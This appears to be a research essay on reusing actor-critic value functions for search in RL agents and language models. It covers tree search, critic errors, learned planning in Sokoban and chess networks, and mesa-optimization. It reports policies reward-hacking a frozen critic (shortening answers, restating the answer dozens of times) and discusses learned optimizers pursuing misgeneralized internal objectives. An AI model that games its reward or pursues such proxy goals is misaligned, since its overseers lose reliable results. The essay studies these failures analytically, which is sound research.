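With an accurate critic, one-step lookahead compares 10 with 9 and goes left. This beats the policy's average of 9.5, but going right and then taking D would earn 18. The lookahead misses this plan because the critic's value for B is an average over the policy's choices, and the policy chooses C nine times in ten. A deeper search scores C and D separately and gives B the value of its best option, 18.

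The same result follows from the old policy's advantages. When the agent switches to a new way of choosing actions, its average return changes by the sum of those advantages for the actions it now takes. Going left has an advantage of +0.5, which accounts for the rise from 9.5 to 10. Going right has an advantage of −0.5 and then taking D at B has an advantage of +9, so the return rises by 8.5. The best plan therefore starts with going right, which the critic correctly rates as worse than average.

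*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to show when choosing among sampled actions helps. The new agent does at least as well as the old policy if its chosen actions have an average advantage of zero or more in the states it visits. A critic of the old policy is therefore the right kind for one-step lookahead, but it has to be accurate in states that the old policy may seldom have reached.

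Retraining the critic could let one-step lookahead take later choices into account. At B, the lookahead would always take D. A critic trained on that behavior would value B at 18, and the lookahead would then choose right at the start. But the agent would also have to explore, because it collects no experience at B if it always goes left.

### Looking further with tree search

Checking every possible plan quickly becomes impractical. With ten actions per step, there are 1,000 plans of three steps and a million of six. Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort on the more promising ones. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, describe a version that runs many simulations before each action. Each simulation has four stages:

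1. **Select.** Starting from the current state, the search moves down the tree by repeatedly following the action with the highest Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)). Q is the action's estimated value so far, p is the policy's probability for it, N counts visits and c is a constant.
2. **Expand.** When the search reaches a state it has not evaluated, it adds that state's most probable actions to the tree.
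3. **Evaluate.** The critic predicts the value of the new state. If the episode ends there, the search can use the actual reward.
4. **Back up.** The search updates the estimated value and visit count of every action on the path.

After the last simulation, the agent favors the action with the most visits. The critic's prediction replaces the rest of the episode, as in bootstrapping, but here it affects the agent's next action and may also affect the agent's training.

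Suppose the search in the example has evaluated B at 9, C at 8 and D at 18. Averaging these gives 11.7 for going right, which is already higher than the 10 for going left. Further visits to D would move the average toward 18.

But the search has to try D first. Suppose c is 1 and, as is standard, untried actions start with a Q of zero. Once the search has tried C, C's score is above 8, while D's is only 0.1 · √N(B), so the search would visit B about 6,400 times before trying D. Liu and colleagues had this problem with PPO's critic, whose values could be in the tens. They solved it by starting the Q of untried actions at the critic's value for the current state. D's Q would then start at 9, and the search would try D on the next visit after C.

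### Critics trained for search

The best-known planners of this kind did not use leftover critics. DeepMind's original AlphaGo had a value network that its designers fitted to an already trained policy for use in search. AlphaZero, a later program for Go, chess and shogi, learns its policy and values from games that it plays against itself using search. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, give its loss as

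(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. The second term moves the policy's probabilities p toward π, the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the third keeps the weights small. Search chose the moves on both sides, so v learns to predict the results of play with search, whereas a PPO critic learns to predict the results of a policy acting without search.

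*ReST-RL* (2025), a method for writing code, also trains a separate value model for search. This model learns from one fixed policy, and its targets include the known rewards of finished answers, so its scores can be used both to guide the search and to choose the final answer.

*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) points out that AlphaZero's planning procedure could in principle use any policy and value networks trained in the same environment, including those of a PPO agent. But a planner needs several things that PPO's value loss does not ask for:

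- a model of what follows each action
- correct ranking of options that branch from the same state
- accurate values in states that the policy rarely visits
- predictions that remain reliable when a search selects the highest ones

### Reusing PPO's critic to write text

Liu and colleagues showed that the critic left over from PPO training can guide a search. They used PPO to train GPT-2 Large, a small language model by current standards, to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They then ran tree search with the unchanged policy and critic, using 50 simulations per token to generate continuations of up to 20 tokens. The table gives the share of positive continuations and their perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

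| Method | Positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the policy | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50 samples, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| One-step lookahead with the critic | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| Tree search with the reward classifier | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Sampling after five times as much PPO training | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| Sampling after ten times as much PPO training | 86.3% | 4.12 |

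The critic accounted for only part of the 34-point gain. With one simulation and one candidate token, the critic had nothing to choose between, so the model wrote its most probable token each time and scored 64.1%. Adding simulations and candidates raised the score steadily, to 79.0% with ten of each and 86.7% with 50.

Replacing the critic with the reward classifier still gave 81.0%, although the classifier was not designed for unfinished text. The critic did about six points better and produced more fluent text, but much of the benefit came from the search itself.

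The critic did not help in choosing among finished samples, where the reward classifier reached 72.2%. This is probably because PPO trains the critic on states where the model picks a token, but not on the completed text. *ReST-RL* avoids this problem by training on finished answers too.

One-step lookahead did much worse than tree search, as in the example with D, but the two methods differed in more than depth. The lookahead took the policy's ten most probable tokens and sampled among them according to the critic's values alone. Tree search also used the policy's probabilities, which probably helped keep the text fluent.

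The policy's probabilities can also lead the search to overlook good options. With ten simulations per token and one of the settings for the final choice, tree search succeeded 67.3% of the time. Flattening these probabilities, so that the search tried unlikely tokens more often, raised the success rate to 84.2%. In the small task, a similar change would lead the search to try D sooner.

Human judges also found the searched text more positive, preferring it in 49% of comparisons and the ordinary samples in 27%. But they judged the ordinary samples closer to the topic in 44% of comparisons and the searched text closer in 37%. When the goal was negative text, the gap in topicality was wider, at 50% to 30%. The reward measured sentiment and not topicality, so optimizing it more strongly could be expected to make the text less topical.

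Gains on other tasks varied. Search cut a measure of toxicity by 34%. When a model wrote background knowledge to help another model answer questions, search raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 58.7% to 59.1%. For a chatbot based on a model with 7 billion parameters, search raised the average reward from 1.72 with the policy alone to 1.75, and human judges preferred the responses produced with search by 5 points. One-step lookahead cut the chatbot's reward to 0.89.

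A leftover critic can also be hard to use. Some PPO implementations rescale rewards by a different factor in each batch, so the critic's values are in unknown units and the search cannot add them to actual rewards. This happened with the chatbot, so Liu and colleagues had to leave the rewards for individual steps out of its search. They also roughly estimate that 50 simulations per token make writing about 100 times slower, though reusing parts of the tree recovers some of the lost speed.

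### Predicting what follows each action

Text is an easy case for a planner because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token, so the search can compute it exactly without a learned model. Board games are almost as convenient, since the rules determine the result of every move. In most other environments, the planner has to approximate the next state.

*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, tested a planner that uses the critic left over from PPO training and an approximate model. In simulated traffic, the planner samples possible first actions from the policy and simulates five steps after each. The policy chooses the remaining actions, and a hand-built model extends the current motion of other road users. The planner scores each first action by adding the rewards from these steps to the critic's discounted value for the final state.

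The reward for ordinary driving is at most 1/110 per step, so five steps add at most about 0.045 to a candidate's score. The critic's value makes up most of the score unless the simulated future includes a serious event, such as a collision, or reaches the goal.

The planner replaces the policy's usual action only if another one scores at least 0.03 higher. With 64 candidates, this raised the average driving score from 93.01 to 93.57 out of 100. The improvement depended on how the other vehicles behaved. Averaged over three sets of test scenes, the scores were:

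| Candidates | Traffic follows recordings | Traffic reacts to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 93.21 | 92.81 |
| 8 | 93.35 | 92.88 |
| 16 | 93.50 | 92.78 |
| 32 | 94.09 | 92.71 |
| 64 | 94.20 | 92.93 |

Search raised the score by one point when other vehicles followed recordings, but made almost no difference when they reacted to the car. The planner's traffic model leaves out such reactions, which may have limited the search. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from the critic and how much from simulating five steps, which could reveal an imminent collision even without the critic.

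Tree search is harder for agents that work on a real computer, because it has to return to earlier states to try other actions, and an agent may be unable to undo a command that deleted files or sent a message. One solution is to choose among proposed actions before carrying any of them out. A critic that predicts Q can score each action directly, but PPO's critic usually predicts only V, so it would still need a model to predict the state each action leads to. Bhandari and colleagues describe earlier work that trained critics to predict Q from a language model's own attempts and used them to guide software engineering and mathematical reasoning.

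Bhandari and colleagues' method, turn-level best-of-N sampling, uses a language model in place of a critic. At each turn, one model proposes four or eight commands, another picks one, and the agent carries out only that command. On 89 terminal tasks, the pass rate of a 35-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four proposals and to 55.2% with eight. For a 375-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four and to 76.7% with eight.

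The agents also needed about 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selector avoided repeating failed commands. However, each attempt used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. The selectors could solve more than 80% of these tasks alone, so some of the gain may have come from a stronger model steering a weaker one. The experiment supports choosing at every turn, but it did not use a trained critic. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a critic trained alongside the policy might do the selector's job with less computation.

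### Ranking options that share a past

Much of what a critic learns concerns how hard a task is, and that is the same for every option a planner compares.

*Unlocking the Critic* measured this in a PPO critic trained on more than 560,000 attempts at mathematics problems. The measure is the chance that a correct attempt gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The critic scored the first part of each attempt:

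| Tokens seen | Attempts at any problem | Attempts at the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens, differences between problems accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the critic's scores. The critic could predict which problems the model would solve, but not which attempts at a given problem would succeed.

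The critic may not explain all of this result. Two attempts can be equally promising after 256 tokens and differ only in what happens later, in which case no critic could rank them. A fairer test compares the critic's values with success rates from repeated completions. *TPPO* (2026) ran this test on changes in value within a response and found that a standard PPO critic got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time. These success rates are noisy estimates, which pulls any critic's score toward 50% when the true changes are small. But VinePPO also found that PPO critics' rankings were barely better than chance, and value flattening would produce the same result.

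*TPPO* redesigned the critic to build its prediction from a running sum of contributions from each token. This raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 percentage points over a standard critic with the same loss.

The sentiment task was probably much easier in this respect. A single word can make a short text positive or negative, so neighboring options can have very different values. In a long proof, the consequences of a step may take thousands of tokens to appear, so a search that looks only a few tokens ahead would be comparing options that the critic can hardly distinguish. A useful search would have to compare much longer stretches of reasoning, which would take far more compute to generate.

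### Positions the policy rarely reaches

In the small task, the agent reaches D in only 5% of episodes, so D has little effect on the value loss, even though the best plan depends on D.

AlphaZero has a similar weakness, even though it trains its values for search. It stores the positions that occur in its games, not all those the search considers, so the search relies on values for many positions that never came up in play.

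Grupen and colleagues tested the consequences in tic-tac-toe, where they could check every legal position. AlphaZero soon learned to play perfectly, but its value output was confidently wrong in about 4% of positions, predicting a loss where the player could force a win or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, the policy output chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. This can happen because the loss function has separate terms for policy and value, and no term that requires them to agree.

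To find such errors in larger games, they made a trained AlphaZero play the move its search ranked lowest. Across 100,000 games of Connect Four, this led to 52,768 different endgame positions with large value errors. Their average squared error was 2.36, where 4 means complete confidence in the wrong result. They selected these positions for their errors, so the average doesn't measure how common such positions are.

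Grupen and colleagues also measured disagreement between the search's move probabilities and a second set proportional to e^v, where v is the predicted value after each move. This measure overstates the problem. Suppose one of seven moves wins, the other six lose, and the search and values are both correct. The search gives the winning move a probability of 1, but the formula gives it only 0.55, so the measured disagreement is 0.59 instead of zero. This helps explain why a version of AlphaZero with very accurate values still scored badly on it. The wrong predictions in won positions are better evidence of a real conflict.

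The same study tried a remedy that made training depend on comparisons between values. On some turns in training games, the program chose moves by one-step lookahead on the value output. It also trained on rotated, mirrored or color-swapped copies of positions where the value output was least consistent. Together, these changes reduced the average squared error in the Connect Four positions from 2.36 to 1.29. A plausible reason is that the program now moved into positions it overestimated, and the game results could correct those estimates, which doesn't happen when engineers freeze a critic and add it to a planner.

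*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares another AlphaZero agent with a perfect Connect Four solver. The agent chose a best move in 78.5% of the positions from its own games, but in only 58.9% of 56 positions reached through random moves. Some of the difference could be due to harder positions. When the agent's policy output also learned from the solver's moves, the figures rose to 84.9% and 76.8%, with the same search procedure and value targets. The weakness therefore came partly from the moves the policy proposed, not only from the value estimates. Programs that play at a professional level can also have such gaps. Grupen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a very strong Go program lost to simple moves that amateurs could easily counter.

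A critic can also fail when conditions differ from those it was trained under. *Unlocking the Critic* used a critic to score the first 1,024 tokens of ordinary attempts. Of the attempts that scored above a fixed threshold, 88% were eventually correct. When the model had to finish within 1,024 tokens, only 21% of the attempts above the threshold were correct. The critic had learned from attempts with much more room to continue, but fewer than 1% of attempts reached their end under this limit. A planner that changes how the agent behaves after the predicted state could cause the same kind of error.

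### When a search selects the critic's mistakes

A planner picks the option with the highest score, so it tends to pick options that the critic overestimates. Suppose a familiar option is worth 10 and the critic predicts this exactly. Ten unfamiliar options are worth 9 each, and the critic's prediction for each is independently and equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. These predictions are right on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one unfamiliar option scores 11. The planner will then choose it and earn 9 instead of 10. Considering more unfamiliar options makes this mistake more likely.

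*Unlocking the Critic* uses a frozen critic as the reward in a method called reward-free policy optimization. The method involves training rather than search, but both favor whatever the critic scores highest, so it shows what can happen when that pressure is strong.

The critic gave longer responses lower scores, even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. In an early run with the raw score as the reward, the policy exploited this by shortening its responses by 73% within 100 updates. The critic's average score went from 0.19 above the actual success rate to 0.70 above it. Accuracy on the test problems fell by 17 points, and the total drop reached 32 points after 230 updates.

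Subtracting an estimate of the length bias from the score helped only for a while. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 21.2% to 29.2% and then fell to 16.2%. By then the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about two.

The pass-or-fail version of the reward avoided this because raising an already high score no longer increased the reward. It did about as well as PPO with correct answers, but neither improved the policy much. The average on four benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 41.1% with the frozen critic and to 41.8% with correct answers.

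A planner that compares a few dozen options optimizes against the critic less than hundreds of updates do, and it doesn't change the policy. It can also limit the damage from the critic's errors by requiring an unfamiliar option to beat the familiar one by some margin. In the example with ten unfamiliar options, a margin of 1.5 would have prevented the mistake. *DriveZero* uses a margin because small differences in score may be noise. Tree search averages many predictions, which reduces the effect of a single overestimate but not of an error shared by all the states in a branch. In the sentiment task, Liu and colleagues' search also included PPO's penalty for departing from the original language model. They warn that leaving it out increases the risk of exploiting the reward.

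*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a correction of this kind to agents that learn from recorded data to reach different goals. With an added soft penalty, the agents' value functions supported long plans and improved several types of agent without retraining, although researchers had considered these functions too unreliable for search. Planning took less than a second. The method also checks each planned path for unusually long jumps, which helps predict whether search will improve a given agent.

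## Whether learned search could take over the critic's estimates

In the planners described so far, engineers connected the critic to a world model and a selection mechanism. Training might also make these connections inside a single network, without anyone designing them. The argument that a critic makes this more likely has three steps:

1. Gradient-based training has difficulty building an evaluator before anything uses one.
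2. The critic's prediction loss builds an evaluator whether or not there is any search, so the evaluator can come first.
3. If the critic shares layers with the actor, a selection mechanism that developed later could use the features behind the critic's predictions.

### The value of a head start

A crude model shows how much an existing evaluator could help. Suppose search adds m · e · s to the agent's return, where m, e and s are the strengths of the world model, the evaluator and the selection mechanism, each between 0 and 1. The gradient for each strength is then the product of the other two, so none can grow while either of the others is zero.

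Networks start with small random weights, so the parts might start slightly above zero. If each part grows at a rate equal to its gradient, the time to reach full strength depends heavily on what already exists:

| Starting strengths | Time to full strength |
|---|---|
| All three at 0.01 | 99 |
| Evaluator at 1, the others at 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Evaluator and world model at 1, selection at 0.01 | 0.99 |

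Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each update. Suppose this removes 5% of each part's strength per unit of time. When all three parts start at 0.01, each gains 0.0001 but loses 0.0005, so search never develops. If the critic's loss holds the evaluator at 1, each of the other two gains 0.01 and loses only 0.0005, so both grow.

In this model, a critic is a large advantage but not enough by itself, because neither the world model nor the selection mechanism can grow if both are at exactly zero.

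The model may also overstate how hard search is to build, because it assumes that incomplete parts are useless. In a box-pushing puzzle, a feature that marks where a box should go next helps even a policy that does no planning. Training could extend such a feature one square at a time, with each extension improving play a little.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) provides some evidence that intermediate stages matter. It describes a "discovery bottleneck" in small language models planning a path through a graph without writing out the steps. A model with 1.6 million parameters got past this bottleneck on simpler graphs when training started with written steps and gradually removed them. But those steps gave the model the intermediate results directly, which a critic's loss does not do.

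### What could block the takeover

In this argument, the designers supply the evaluator by choosing the critic's loss and attaching the critic's output to the network. The argument therefore applies to a common type of agent, but it can't explain how search would arise in a network trained without a critic, such as a language model trained with GRPO.

Taking over the critic's estimates also requires the actor and critic to share layers. If they are separate networks, the actor has no access to the critic's features, so learned search would need another evaluator. That evaluator may be able to use the actor's own features, since Garcin and colleagues found almost as much information about value in separate actors as in their critics.

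Even in shared layers, the policy may not use the value features. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of language models, separates two kinds of evidence. A probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activity, can show that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change that activity and check whether the output changes. If the policy reuses the critic, changing the value features for one possible future should change which action the agent takes.

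A learned search would also have to evaluate states the network has only predicted, while the critic's loss trains the network to evaluate the state the agent is in. In a network that runs each layer once, the layers that compute value features may already have run by the time a later layer predicts the next state. The network might then need a second evaluator in later layers, and the critic's loss would not train that evaluator. A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly, so it could use the same weights to evaluate its own predictions.

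The scores would also have to be good enough to help. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), a frozen model ranked plans from a learned proposer usefully, but its rankings of plans from a search were close to chance. A selection mechanism that received near-chance scores would hardly improve the return, so training would hardly strengthen the mechanism.

A learned planner can partly compensate for an unreliable critic. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner network that receives the critic's value for a plan's predicted final state, along with the gradient of that value. The planner can learn during training when to ignore both. This shows that a network can learn to use a critic for planning, but because engineers provided the connections, it doesn't show that a network would develop them itself.

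### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The best evidence about learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network used in most of this research, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. Its three recurrent layers keep a grid of internal activity that matches the squares of the board, and they run three times before each move. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure, but it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move.

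Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a DRC trained on 250 million moves. They trained linear probes on the network's activity at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes given only the visible board, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

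Together, the predictions formed routes connecting boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as they should if the network was improving a plan.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as "never" and to point toward the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits that used random probes:

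| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random edits varied widely between probes, but the trained probes clearly gave more control over the agent's behavior.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in a DRC trained on two billion moves. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead. On hard levels, editing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure was 82.5% if success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious dead end.

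The agent also sometimes walked in circles before touching a box. Its plans improved faster while it circled than at comparable points in other episodes, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to delay while its plan developed, even though each step reduced its reward.

None of this proves that the network searches, since it could improve one plan without comparing alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network holds several plans at once, with a value for each, and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

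### Competing routes

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the same network's weights as well as its activity and found more parts of a search. The network has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number per square. The paper identified 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels", most of which represent future movement in a particular direction. Strong activity at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

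Clearing these channels' memory between moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

The weights between path channels do much of the work of the three parts of a search:

- **World model:** some weights extend a route from one square to the next in the direction of movement. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity that stops the extension, so the weights contain part of the game's rules.
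- **Evaluator:** targets start positive activity, and negative activity from an obstacle spreads back along a route and weakens it. The network can then develop another route.
- **Selection mechanism:** channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. If two routes compete, the one with slightly stronger activity eliminates the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two by intervening. When they made the negative activity at obstacles positive, routes that would have weakened stayed active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights through which the channels suppress each other left both routes active.

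This changes the 2024 study's conclusion, because the network does hold competing routes and choose between them. But it compares pieces of routes by their strength at particular squares, which differs from predicting the return from each complete plan. Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and weights. Some behavior remains unexplained, such as when the agent interrupts its work on one box to move another.

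### The critic's part in these plans

The DRC seems to be a good candidate for learned search taking over the critic's estimates, because it is recurrent and its actor and critic share nearly all of the network. In the 2024 study, both outputs were computed from the same final layer of 256 units, and the value loss had a weight of 0.25.

The critic's output cannot take part in planning, because the network computes it after the recurrent layers have finished and never sends it back to them. Learned search could therefore take over the critic's estimates only by using the features from which the critic computes them.

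In the same study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the critic's output from the recurrent layers. A probe given activity from the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation. Probes given one square at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and there was no sign that their predictions reflected the values of different plans. A probe given only the average activity over the board did almost as well as the whole-board probe.

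The likely explanation is that the critic counts the squares on the planned route. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, each box placed on a target earns 1, and finishing the level earns 10. Ignoring discounting, an agent with four boxes to place and 30 steps to go can expect a return of 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. Once the network has a route, the route's length accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty about the return. The 2025 study similarly concluded that the critic probably counts active squares in the path channels, but neither study tested this by intervention.

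If this is right, the critic uses the plan to predict the return, whereas the takeover argument wrongly assumes that the network uses the critic to evaluate plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares from a box to a target and started the network with each route missing only two squares. The agent chose the longer route, even though its step penalties would total at least 0.6 more. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one still two, the agent chose the shorter. The network normally prefers short routes because it finishes building them sooner, not because it scores them higher. This was one artificial level, but a search that compared predicted returns should have chosen the shorter route both times.

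The critic's loss could still have helped build the plans by improving how the network represents routes, rather than by supplying an evaluator. If the critic counts squares on the route, reducing its errors requires the network to represent the route's length accurately, which would strengthen the path channels. In the crude model above, this could also give search a head start.

The order of events during training might help to settle this. Suppression between directions appeared between 10 and 19 million steps, within the first 1% of training, and most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within 70 million steps. These timelines cover the plans and the selection mechanism, so they do not show whether value features became accurate first.

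### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have removed the value loss from an agent of this kind and looked for plans. Two studies from 2026 came close. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) used plan probes on new Sokoban agents with two and four recurrent layers. The deeper network had more complete plans at first, but the shallower one caught up within a few moves. Both networks produced the action and the value from the same final state.

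In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that repeats the same block of layers until its action probabilities settle. In Sokoban, the best future pushes became easier to predict from the transformer's activity with each repetition. The policy and critic shared the repeated block, and training included the value loss. They also trained actors with separate critics on recorded data, but the evidence of plans comes from the Sokoban agent.

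The simplest version of the missing experiment would give the critic its own network. The actor would still learn from advantages, but its layers would receive no gradient from the value loss. Researchers could train this agent until it solved as many levels as an ordinary DRC, then run the same probes and interventions on both. If both agents' plans were equally strong, the actor would not need gradient from the value loss to form them.

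If the plans were weaker, the result would be harder to interpret, because the value loss could have helped with either the routes or their evaluation. A more direct test of reuse would be to edit the features that the critic reads for one of two competing routes, without changing the routes, and check whether the agent switches routes. This may be impossible in the DRC if those features are the routes.

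### Planning without a critic

Chess may offer independent evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network processes several possible move sequences and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

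However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela is trained like AlphaZero, so its policy output learns to match the results of an engineered search and its layers also feed a value output. Look-ahead planning in this network therefore did not arise unprompted, and it isn't evidence of what would happen without a value loss.

Language models come closer. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found planning in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The base model learned only to predict the next token, so no critic could have contributed to its planning. Instruction tuning improved this existing ability. The study looked for internal features that represent a later token and influence the tokens leading up to it. The model planned on some coding tasks and improvised on others, and it sometimes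 chose wrongly between competing plans.

This shows that a network can learn to plan without a critic, but the study's definition of planning doesn't require the network to predict how good each plan is. A model could learn to prefer certain continuations because they are common in its training text.

### Value neurons in language models

A language model may also contain something like a critic without a value output. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. After they removed the probe's least important inputs, it predicted about as well using less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. They call these "value neurons".

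The predictions were only modestly accurate, however. The value neurons were read before the model had written any of its answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, their score was higher 67% of the time for a question the model would get right than for one it would get wrong. Question length alone achieved 62%, and for one model it predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is, which would not help a search choose between possible answers.

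Xu and colleagues also switched off the top 1% of value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. They tested factual recall for only one layer, and it stayed about the same.

These results show that the neurons are important, but not that the model uses them to evaluate anything. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that the selected neurons may overlap with neurons with unusually large activity. A mathematics answer is also much longer than a factual one, so general damage to the network has more chances to cause an error.

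A second probe is more relevant to search. It predicts how much each paragraph of an answer raises or lowers the chance of success, which is similar to the TD error. Xu and colleagues had models write four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random. Language models therefore contain information that can help choose between steps, but here the researchers trained the probe and built the selection mechanism.

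Xu and colleagues suggest why a policy might contain such information. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the best policy satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where τ sets how strongly the objective favors randomness. When a model writes text for a reward that comes only at the end, Q(s, a) is the value of the text after adding token a. Each token's log-probability would then measure how much that token changes the value, and the policy would already be an evaluator.

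Real models do not seem to follow this relationship closely. When Xu and colleagues chose paragraphs by average log-probability, accuracy was 64.2%, slightly worse than random choice. The probe must have used information that is not directly visible in the probabilities.

A learned search may not need a critic's features. The Sokoban network developed its own way of comparing routes, although a critic was present during training, and language models can carry value information without a value output. If networks often develop evaluators this way, a critic would still help search develop sooner, but removing it would not reliably prevent search.

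### Would a reused critic set the system's goal?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score highly on an objective represented within it. If training produces such a system, the system is a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. This definition depends on how a system works inside, not on how successful its behavior looks.

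Under this definition, a critic that only trains the actor does not give the agent a mesa-objective. If a learned search scored its plans with the critic's features, those scores would become the mesa-objective. After training, the agent would pursue high scores whether or not they still predicted reward.

One of Hubinger and colleagues' examples shows how a critic with low prediction error in training could still mislead a search later. An agent earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. A critic trained there could predict returns perfectly by measuring the distance to the nearest red object. In a new maze with blue doors, a search using this critic would lead the agent to other red objects.

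Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer and that the activity in its path channels is a learned value function. Whether the network qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "objective represented within it". It usually favors short routes because of the speed at which routes grow, not because of any score, so the scores alone don't fully explain its choices. The path-channel activity also doesn't match the critic's predictions, which account for step costs, so if this network has a goal of its own, the critic's output does not define it.

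Beren Millidge makes a related distinction between direct and amortized optimizers in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer, such as tree search, computes a solution to each new problem as it arises, while an amortized optimizer, such as a trained policy, learns from many earlier problems and then answers in one step. The critic is also amortized, because it has learned to predict returns without simulating the future. Many planners combine the two approaches, using a learned value function to avoid searching to the end.

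A learned search that reused a critic would be a hybrid of this kind inside a single network. Millidge thinks this is possible but expects architecture to be the main constraint, because search needs repetition and branching, which are difficult in a network that runs a fixed number of layers once. Language models can partly avoid this limit by passing information through the text they write. The DRC avoids it through recurrence, which may be one reason the clearest evidence of learned search comes from this network.

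Millidge's account also suggests that a hybrid's goal would depend on both the reward function and the critic's training data, because search can lead the agent far from situations where its critic is reliable.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner warns against assuming that an agent wants whatever its training rewarded. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the resulting agent may never represent reward or try to obtain it. Likewise, the critic's predictions in an ordinary actor-critic system determine which actions become more likely, but the actor need not seek high predictions. On this view, a reused critic would affect the agent's goal only as far as its features influence decisions, and other learned preferences could matter just as much.

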